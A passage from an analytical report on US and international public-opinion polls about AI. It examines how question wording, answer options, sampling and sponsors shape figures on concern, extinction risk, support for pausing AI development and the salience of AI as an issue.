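| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2021 Pew worded the question slightly differently, beginning with a short definition and asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have made people think of speech recognition rather than chatbots. The change doesn't seem to have mattered much, since 37% were mostly concerned under the old wording and 38% under the new one a year later. However, a real change in opinion could have cancelled out an effect of the wording.

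The share of people who told Pew they were mostly concerned about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew asked the same question both times, so the wording can't explain the rise. ChatGPT came out two weeks before the first survey, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared between the two. Many people also tried a chatbot for the first time during those months. Pew's results don't show which of these things worried them.

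The total rose from 37% to 52% by August 2023 and has barely changed since, so the rise is not evidence that Americans are still becoming more worried.

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup's headline, that Americans have cooled towards AI, is true of the last year but not of the last three. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that rise may have come from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%.

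Annenberg has the best evidence on short-term change because it interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share of the full sample expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could easily be chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. So opposition to local AI projects can grow quickly while opinion of the technology stays about the same.

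Annenberg's repeated interviews also show that most people aren't making up their answers on the spot. People's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Many people could have changed their answers between interviews, but the correlation is much too high for the answers to be random.

### Young people and Democrats

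The total stayed steady because changes in different age groups cancelled each other out. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans under 30 who were mostly concerned rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The margins of error for single age groups are wider than the ±1.8 points for Pew's whole sample, but the older group's figure fell in every survey, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gallup found an even bigger change among adults under 30, with the share who thought AI did more harm than good rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

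Party differences have changed too. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mostly concerned, but by 2025 the parties were level, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mostly concerned, according to Roser. Because the national total was the same in 2023 and 2026, Democrats must have become more worried and Republicans less. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 may have contributed, since people often judge a technology partly by who promotes it, but none of these polls tests that.

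The apparent gap between the parties also depends on the answer options. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points. The parties nearly agree on the pace of development, as 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI is advancing too quickly.

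### Other countries

Polls outside the United States seem to contradict each other. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. But when Pew Research Center asked about excitement and concern in 25 countries in 2025, 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

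Asking about each feeling separately can't explain this alone, because people with equally mixed feelings would add equally to both sides. The choice of countries probably matters more. Nine of Pew's 25 countries are in the European Union, and Europeans tend to be warier of AI than people in Asia or Africa. Which feelings Gallup listed may also matter.

Some of Gallup's results also leave out everyone who hasn't heard of AI. In 25 of the countries, most adults who are aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. If only half of a country's adults have heard of AI and 60% of those are hopeful, only 30% of all adults have said they are hopeful. Excluding people who haven't heard of AI is sensible, because they can't have a view of it, but it means that a majority in these results may not be a majority of all adults.

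Americans are among the most pessimistic about AI in these comparisons. In Pew's survey, about half of Americans, Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were mostly concerned about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which covers 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. But most Americans told Ipsos that AI's effect on society today was mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

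The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes similar international figures. The share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In 2025, 52% said these products made them nervous, so at least 11% must have agreed with both statements.

The same report calls South-East Asian countries some of the most optimistic in the world, and says that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to profoundly change their lives within five years. That expectation isn't evidence of optimism by itself, since a translator who expects to lose her job to AI would share it.

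### Why countries differ

Some of the differences between countries may come from how people answer surveys. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows how many people agree with each of eight statements, and people in some countries are more willing to agree with almost any statement. Agreement is very high in Indonesia and China, and Japan's is among the lowest. The statements include both excitement and nervousness about AI, so low agreement with all of them could mean that people in Japan have weak feelings about AI or that they are reluctant to agree with pollsters.

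A simple remedy is to subtract one answer from the other. Suppose two countries have the same opinions, and 50% of people in each would normally say they are excited and 40% that they are nervous. If an extra 15% of people in the second country agree with any statement, its figures will be 65% and 55%. It will look more excited and more nervous than the first, but excitement leads by 10 points in both.

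Subtraction doesn't correct for a preference for middle answers. In the 1990s, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than North American students did. If South Koreans do the same, that could partly explain their low figure for concern in Pew's survey, which offered "equally concerned and excited" as a middle answer. It would also lower their figure for excitement.

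Translation may also explain some of the differences between countries, because words for "concerned" and "nervous" vary in strength from one language to another. It might also explain why English-speaking countries resemble each other. Ipsos found Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons more nervous and less excited than most, and YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a similar split. But these countries also share news and social media. Comparing English- and French-speaking Canadians would help to separate the effects of language and shared media, since both groups have the same government and economy. Language can't fully explain the results, because Italians, Brazilians and Greeks were about as concerned as Americans.

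The word "AI" means different things to different people. In Gallup's test interviews, people mostly thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". Lau and Nugroho explain that an abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now names familiar tools and uses, with different examples in each country. That makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries are judging slightly different products.

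Sampling problems are probably worst in poorer countries. Ipsos runs its international surveys online, and where many people lack good internet access, those it reaches tend to be richer, more urban and better educated. IT-Online notes that in Pew's international survey, frequent internet users and people with more education were more enthusiastic about AI. An online sample is therefore likely to look too optimistic. Suppose half of a country's people use the internet regularly, and 60% of them are enthusiastic about AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. An online poll would find 60% when the true figure was 45%.

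None of this could easily explain the whole gap between the United States, where about half of adults were mostly concerned, and South Korea, where 16% were. Nearly all South Koreans are online, and Pew asked people in both countries the same question. Smaller gaps are much less reliable, so a difference of three places in a ranking of countries means very little.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

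Pew asked AI experts and the American public the same questions in 2024 and published the comparison in 2025. The experts expected AI to do much more good than the public did, as Stanford HAI's charts show. Over the next 20 years, 84% of experts expected a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the public. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%. Most of the public (64%) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, while 14% expected little difference and 5% expected more jobs. Among the experts, 33% expected little difference and 19% expected more jobs.

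Pew drew its experts from people in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The results therefore represent those who chose to answer, and Pew could not correct for those who didn't because there is no official list of AI experts. Specialists in AI risk, or engineers who build the largest models but rarely publish, might have answered differently.

People who follow AI closely seem to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. In Quinnipiac's results, 40% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI thought it would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to be very concerned, by 50% to 31%. These results don't fit well with the idea that people worry about AI because they don't understand it, although respondents rated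 their own knowledge and may have misjudged it.

Experts also differ from the public in ways other than knowledge. People who like AI are more likely to make a career of it. Most AI researchers are also men, and many are very well paid. In the same poll, 42% of men expected more good than harm, compared with 26% of women. Households earning over $200,000 a year were the only income group in which more people expected good (52%) than harm (41%). The gap would probably shrink if experts were compared with other well-paid men, though the poll's richest group is too small to show by how much.

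Many of the optimists in ESPAI also saw a real chance of catastrophe, so Pew's questions about medicine and schools can't show whether experts fear catastrophe less than the public does.

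## How many people fear that AI could end humanity, and how far does the answer depend on wording?

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who seemed to fear that AI could end humanity ranged from 27% to 73%, mostly because the polls asked different questions. A clear majority accept that AI might destroy humanity, but far fewer think it likely. There is little good evidence that either share jumped after the industry's warnings in September.

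### The questions side by side

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Under a headline about "terrified" Americans, Landymore reported a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

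Other pollsters asked how likely AI is to end humanity. In a Yahoo News survey from October 2025, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The following summer, 27% of voters told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely. The Economist's September poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), included a question on how serious the risks of AI are. CBS News asked about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

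Answers varied just as much in 2023. That May, two weeks before the one-sentence extinction statement, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter rules, 76% of voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and 44% chose at least "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, asked a similar question but limited it to a set period.

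| Poll | Date | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | 4,415 adults, online | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% agreed |
| AIPI | 2023 | Voters, online | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 76% yes |
| YouGov | 2023 | Adults, opt-in panel | How likely is AI to wipe out humanity? | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults, online | How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
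| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults, opt-in panel | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How big is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
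| CBS News | September 2026 | Adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | Adults, opt-in panel | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Adults, random phone numbers | How concerned are you that AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

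The 2023 results in the table already range from 22% to 76%, so rapid changes in opinion can't be the main reason for the spread in 2026. Questions about what AI "could" do got 76% in 2023 and 73% in 2026.

### Concerned that it could potentially happen

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand could accept the wording of Quinnipiac's question. "Future" has no deadline, "could potentially" requires only a possibility, and AI might threaten human survival without ending it. The question measures how concerned people feel, and people can feel very concerned about something they don't expect. A passenger who learned that her plane had a 1% chance of crashing would be very concerned, though she would still expect to land.

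The question "How concerned are you" is also ambiguous. Some people take into account how likely they think the disaster is. Others report only how bad it would be, so they might answer "very concerned" even if they think it nearly impossible. YouGov's long-running question about AI causing "the end of the human race" has the same problem.

Roser describes Quinnipiac's 73% as people who "believe there is a risk that AI could threaten the survival of humanity". But Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about that possibility, not whether they believed it was real. The share who believe there is a risk could be higher than 73%, because another 14% were "not so concerned" and many of them may think the risk is real but small. If they all do, 87% of Americans believe there is a risk. The figure would be lower if some of the 73% were only reacting to how awful extinction sounds. To find out,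 Quinnipiac would have to ask people directly whether they think there is any such risk.

Counting people who are "somewhat concerned" as well as those who are "very concerned" nearly doubles Quinnipiac's figure, from 38% to 73%. It nearly triples the figure in another survey by YouGov, from 14% to 41%. That survey asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. A reporter can truthfully use either number, but "very concerned" is much closer to what most readers understand by fear.

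The 41% is also strange because 70% of people in YouGov's 2023 poll thought nuclear weapons, which are a technology, were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The two surveys differ in date and in what they measured, but people who heard "a technology" probably weren't thinking of nuclear weapons. Their survey also covered privacy, misinformation and children's development, which would bring phones and social media to mind.

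Quinnipiac's 73% also does not measure fear of a machine uprising. When its interviewers asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. At least 25% of Americans must therefore be concerned about human survival but worry more about people using AI than about AI acting alone.

### What people mean by likely

Questions about how likely extinction is are less precise than they seem, because people use "somewhat likely" very loosely. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% of Americans said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62% said the same of an act of God, so at least 32% must have said both. Only one cause can wipe out humanity, so nobody can consistently give both a better than even chance. Those respondents were therefore using "somewhat likely" for something they should put at 50% or less.

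In the same poll, 25% of respondents thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Some of them may believe that, but others were probably treating "likely" as "can't rule it out", or clicking through a long list. The 44% who said the same about AI is less striking by comparison, although the 19-point difference still suggests that people took AI more seriously.

The 53% in Yahoo's survey and the 27% in The Argument's are harder to reconcile. For a change in opinion to explain the gap, the share would have had to halve in eight months, when hardly any other poll showed Americans becoming less worried. Yahoo's phrase "destroy humanity" may have sounded broader than The Argument's "go extinct", since AI could ruin human life without killing everyone. The gap may also be partly because Yahoo polled all adults and The Argument only registered voters. An even larger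 share of Yahoo's respondents (63%) thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, so at least some of them expected humanity to lose control but survive.

The time frame in the question makes a large difference. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), the full report on Rethink's poll, estimates that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, compared with 22% within 50. Most of the polls in the table set no time frame, so their respondents may have been thinking of the next decade or of centuries from now.

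People also answer differently when they have to compare AI with other dangers. Only 4% in Rethink's poll picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. A person can honestly call extinction from AI likely in one poll and not choose it from a list of causes in another.

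Politico's scale mixes labels for probability with labels for size. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but a "moderate" risk of extinction could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) offered a cruder choice between a "realistic" and an "unrealistic" prospect. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could reasonably pick either.

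Some headlines then made Politico's results sound more emotional. The Express Tribune accurately wrote that a majority "see risk", but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported fear instead, and Landymore's headline reported terror. Of the 63%, 26 points came from people who called the risk moderate and 37 from people who called it significant or almost certain. The 17% who said "almost certain" are the most likely to be terrified, but this was an online poll, and careless clicking inflates rare answers.

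### Experiments with wording

There are few published split-sample experiments on AI and extinction, so most evidence on framing effects comes from comparing separate polls or from experiments on other subjects.

For AI, the closest thing to a test of wording is the polling on the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of Americans supported the pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov had tried several framings, and support varied only from 58% to 61%. Elsey and Moss suggested that their own wording was more neutral. More people in their poll took neither side, but that explains little of the gap, because support among those who did take a side was 67% in their poll and between 72% and 76% in YouGov's. Wording changed the size of the majority, but every version found more support than opposition.

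Questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement can distort results more. In an experiment described by Pew, 55% of Americans agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When others had to choose between military strength and good diplomacy, only 33% chose strength. Reuters and Ipsos reported how many people agreed or disagreed in 2023 that AI poses risks to humanity, so their result may have the same weakness. Making people choose between "AI poses a risk to humanity's future" and "humanity will be able to manage AI safely" would have made it harder to agree out of habit.

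Support for a ban depends partly on the verb in the question. In 1940 the American pollster Donald Rugg asked whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and 54% of those with an opinion said yes. When he asked whether it should "allow" them, 75% said no. Forbidding and not allowing are the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Fewer people might therefore support a ban on superintelligence when asked whether to prohibit it than when asked whether companies should be allowed to build it.

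Results also differ when people choose feelings from a list instead of rating their concern on a scale. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 2 April, people ticked every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Less than two weeks earlier, 80% had told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about AI. People who are only slightly concerned can say so on a scale, but may not bother to tick "concerned" on a list.

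Pollsters often begin with a short introduction, which can favour one side even when every word is true. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) told people that AI had brought "new capacities and efficiencies in many fields", that it might cause harm or be misused, and that there had "thus" been calls to regulate it. This introduction mentions both benefits and dangers, but "thus" presents regulation as the natural response, and there is no mention that anybody opposes it.

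The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used dangerously, "for instance" by making biological or nuclear weapons or by blackmailing users. Of all adults surveyed, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The share saying yes is surprisingly low, given that the question supplied examples of the dangers and asked only whether AI *could* be used in such ways.

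The next question in that survey was whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. Respondents had just read about nuclear weapons and blackmail, and what people read or answer first can change their later answers a good deal. In a Pew experiment from December 2008, 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. Bullfinch could have measured the effect by asking half its sample about safety rules first.

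### Slow, stop or carry on

CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Other pollsters have found support for a halt ranging from 30% to about two-thirds, but their results mostly agree with CBS's once you account for the answer choices they offered.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between caution and speed. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) is a survey for the Future of Life Institute. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% took that view.

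| Poll | What it offered | Drawback or rival mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options on pace | None in the two main options | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is "good enough", or continue | Benefits of advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | None | Just under two-thirds in favour |
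| Balara, December 2025 | Careful or rapid development | China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Labow, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | None | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Quinnipiac's 30% support for a pause and Politico's 48% were recorded only weeks apart. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and carrying on, while Quinnipiac's could also choose to slow down, and 47% did. If about four in ten of that 47% would choose a pause when slowing down isn't an option, the two polls agree. A pause therefore looks like the second choice of many people who would prefer a slowdown.

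Politico's wording is also fairer than wording that gives a reason for only one side, because it links a pause to reducing the risks and development to large benefits. However, "good enough" describes AI as a product that already works well, and many people who are tired of new phone features might agree without thinking about extinction.

Adding "until proven safe" makes a pause easier to support, because rejecting it sounds like approving of unsafe AI. Russell and Tegmark could both support the superintelligence statement for the same reason, though they disagreed about whether it was a ban. A poll could separate support for a ban from support for a pause by asking what should happen if scientists still can't agree after ten years that superintelligence is safe.

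Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions a drawback, "even if it slows down AI development", but two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and for them a slowdown is a benefit. In the same poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important to set guardrails for AI. Support for the safety standards was only five points lower, even though they are a stricter policy and the question stated a drawback. A harder question would mention a drawback people would mind, such as new medicines arriving years later or a local factory losing orders.

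Only two in ten voters chose rapid development to stay ahead of China, even though Fox's question named that rivalry, the main argument against slowing down. But "careful" is a very attractive word, since its opposite is "careless" and even a company that wants to move fast would call itself careful. The headline's phrase, "go slow", wasn't an option in the poll. A fairer test would be "develop AI more slowly, even if China takes the lead".

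Americans rate competition with China fairly low. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. But they rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, as a president deciding on a pause might.

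People are much more divided over a slowdown that depends on other countries. Fox News found in May 2026 that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 company employees, asked for such an international effort, so its supporters can't assume that the large majorities who favour "slower" would back the plan.

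### Federal power over state laws

In the United States, much of the fight over regulation concerns pre-emption, in which Congress stops the states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Advocates of regulation often cite polls showing that voters strongly oppose pre-emption. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that collects such polls, reports that 81% of likely voters agreed that Congress should not ban state laws. The question used an agreement format, named a cause that nearly everyone supports ("protecting kids' safety and privacy online"), and covered far more than AI. A voter could agree and still want a single national law on frontier AI.

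A question worded to favor the other side, such as "Should Congress replace fifty conflicting sets of AI rules with one clear national standard?", would probably also get a majority, since few people want conflicting rules. A better question would explain what each side thinks would go wrong and ask people which approach they prefer.

AIPI is an advocacy group, but its 2026 report compares several policies, which is more informative than an 81% figure from a question about children. In its June survey, mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, and overriding state laws did worst. The report also presents the opposing case fairly, including the argument that premature rules would give up economic gains and "cede strategic ground to China".

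### Who pays for the poll?

A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything by choosing the wording, putting alarming questions first, and publishing only the answers it likes. For example, someone could have reported either 51% or 61% support for the pause proposed in 2023 by choosing between YouGov's and Rethink's questions.

Two polls on the extinction statement show how hard it is to isolate a sponsor's influence. In June 2023, Rethink found that about 59% of American adults agreed with the statement's one sentence. AIPI found 70% agreement among voters that year. Both polls used the same sentence, but their samples and surrounding questions differed, so the 11-point gap doesn't prove that AIPI tilted its survey.

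Polls paid for by AI companies would be the natural comparison, but few public ones on pauses, bans or extinction seem to exist, perhaps because companies keep their research private or expect to dislike the answers. Readers therefore mostly see advocacy polls from one side. Polls for news organisations partly help, since editors don't need a particular policy to win, though they benefit from a striking headline.

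Independent polls by Quinnipiac, CBS and AP-NORC all found that far more Americans want AI to slow down than to speed up. Advocates' figures point the same way, but they are less reliable when they imply support for a complete halt or for a particular law.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 change minds?

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei issued their warnings between 8 and 12 September, and Public First began its interviews for Politico on 13 September. SmarterArticles concluded that the week "did move the numbers" and that belief in extinction "rose on cue".

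The evidence doesn't support that. The article compares the 53% in an earlier Yahoo survey who thought AI was *likely* to destroy humanity with the 63% who later told Politico there was at least a *moderate risk*. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten could belong to the 63% but not to the 53%. Concern would seem to have more than doubled if the baseline were The Argument's 27%, and to have fallen if it were AIPI's 76% from 2023.

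Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question before and after, as Quinnipiac did in March and September 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share who expected more good stayed at 34%. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share expecting more harm had risen 11 points in the year to March, so the large increase came before the warnings.

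This is good evidence against a general turn away from AI, but a poll of about 1,400 people, like Quinnipiac's in March, can easily miss a real change of three or four points. The question is also about everyday life, so someone could become much more afraid of extinction in September and still expect AI to help with everyday tasks such as her tax return.

A YouGov question about extinction itself comes closer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The increase among liberals is far too large to be due to chance, but it took place over three years, so these figures don't show how much of it came after Coxon resigned.

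The political split is consistent with people following their leaders. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings, and conservatives were no more worried than in 2023. But liberals may have begun to worry more when he returned to office and promoted AI, long before September. Even among Trump's 2024 voters, 60% told Politico that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

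YouGov's article on the Economist poll of 18–21 September says that concerns were "rising quickly", and YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. These are the best signs that the warnings raised concern, which wouldn't be surprising after several days of frightening news. Neither title shows how much of the rise came after 8 September, and opinions formed in such a week may fade.

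About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem powerful. Someone who already distrusted AI companies could hear these warnings and become angrier at the companies without becoming more afraid of AI.

A pollster could still learn something about September by repeating the extinction question to the people interviewed that summer. Their answers would show who changed their minds and whether the change lasted.

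### A test for the next poll

A reader who comes across a new figure on AI and extinction can check it in a few minutes:

1. Find the exact question and all the answer options. Without them, the percentage means very little.
2. Check whether people reported a possibility ("could"), a probability ("likely") or a feeling ("concerned"), and whether the headline has swapped one for another.
3. Look at the strongest answer by itself. If 73% becomes 38% without "somewhat", much of the concern is mild.
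4. Read what came just before the question, including any examples or introduction, and ask whether an opponent would call it fair.
5. For a policy, see whether respondents could choose a milder option, and whether the question mentioned a cost that would matter to them.
6. Treat a figure as a rise or fall only if the same pollster asked the same question of the same kind of sample, and ignore changes of less than about four points unless the samples were very large.

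## Does concern voiced in polls show up in priorities and behaviour?

Far more people say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks about it than name it unprompted as a national problem. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. That month, only about 1% named technology of any kind when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Behaviour is harder to interpret. Americans are using AI more often, and they nearly always vote against AI data centres when they get the chance, but neither is strong evidence of whether they fear a catastrophe.

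### Problems people name without help

A question about the dangers of AI measures how people react once the subject is raised. An open question, which offers no list of answers, measures what researchers call salience, or how high an issue ranks when people name their own concerns.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed in 1987 that listing issues in a survey question can greatly change which ones people call most important. They asked one group of Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 2% named energy shortages, public schools, abortion or pollution. They offered a second group those four issues, with the option of naming something else, and 60% chose one of the four.

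Every month Gallup (2026) asks a random sample of adults by phone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" These are some of the answers from 2026, mostly from the running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*:

| Answer | January | April | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any economic problem | 28% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 31% |
| Government or poor leadership | 32% | 28% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
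| Immigration | 10% | 11% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | Under 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Advancement of computers or technology | Under 0.5% | 1% | Under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

The last row shows no clear trend. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July, so a figure rounded to 1% represents between 6 and 17 of them, and a few answers could account for the whole rise since then.

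Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted some worries about AI under other categories. Someone who said AI was taking people's jobs might appear under unemployment, for example. But even if every September answer about unemployment, wages and technology was about AI, the total would be only about 3%. Some of the 30% who named the government may have meant that it was failing to regulate AI, but probably not many did.

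As with ranked lists, a low figure doesn't mean people are unconcerned, because respondents gave Gallup an average of only about 1.3 answers each. Few Americans name the environment either, though many worry about climate change.

Salience can change quickly after a major event. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East in February, but 8% did in April, after the war with Iran began. The industry's warnings about AI in September had no comparable effect on that month's figure, but Gallup started that month's interviews on 1 September, so many people may have answered before the warnings.

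Slightly more people choose AI as a priority when pollsters include it in a list of issues. In The Argument's poll of voters, 6% ranked it among their top two issues. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included the cost of living. Though only predictions, these answers matter because staff advise politicians on what they can safely ignore. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that voters' own top priorities in October were the economy, health care and the Iran war.

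Few people elsewhere seem to put AI first either. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and territories an open question about their own country, and their answers were most often about the economy, work, governance and safety.

### Which harms worry people most?

When people explain in their own words why they distrust AI, they mostly describe things that already happen. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked an online panel of Americans, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" The pollster sorted each answer by its main concern.

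| Main concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and mistakes | 21% |
| Malicious use | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% |
| Deepfakes and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous, or a "Terminator scenario" | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environment | 2% |
| Education and cheating | 1% |

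These figures are shares of the people who named a danger, although Civiqs describes them as shares of Americans. Civiqs left out people who didn't think AI was unsafe or whose answers were confused, and the figures still add up to 100%.

Extinction has no separate row and would presumably fall under autonomous AI. "Lack of control" sounds similar but mostly refers to weak regulation and to companies that put profit first. The ranking also depends on how finely Civiqs divided the answers. A single category for deception, combining misinformation and deepfakes, would have ranked first with 29%.

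Jobs probably rank low because people seldom use the word "unsafe" about losing a job. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a lower figure from a narrower Gallup question, with 27% of workers worried about technology making their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. A worker can expect shorter hours without expecting the whole job to disappear.

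### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint by Sarah Shoker and other critics that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*.

In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines chosen at random from different sets. Some presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others emphasized its benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

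People who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In general, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones, which is consistent with Civiqs's poll results.

This is good evidence against the critics' simplest argument, that one fear replaces another in a reader's mind. Their stronger argument is about limited resources such as front pages, research grants and time in Congress. Ratings of concern have no such limit, because a person can rate ten dangers as very serious. To test for competition, researchers could ask people to divide a fixed budget between present and future harms after reading the headlines. Reading a few headlines once may also have a very different effect from years of news coverage.

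### Using a technology they worry about

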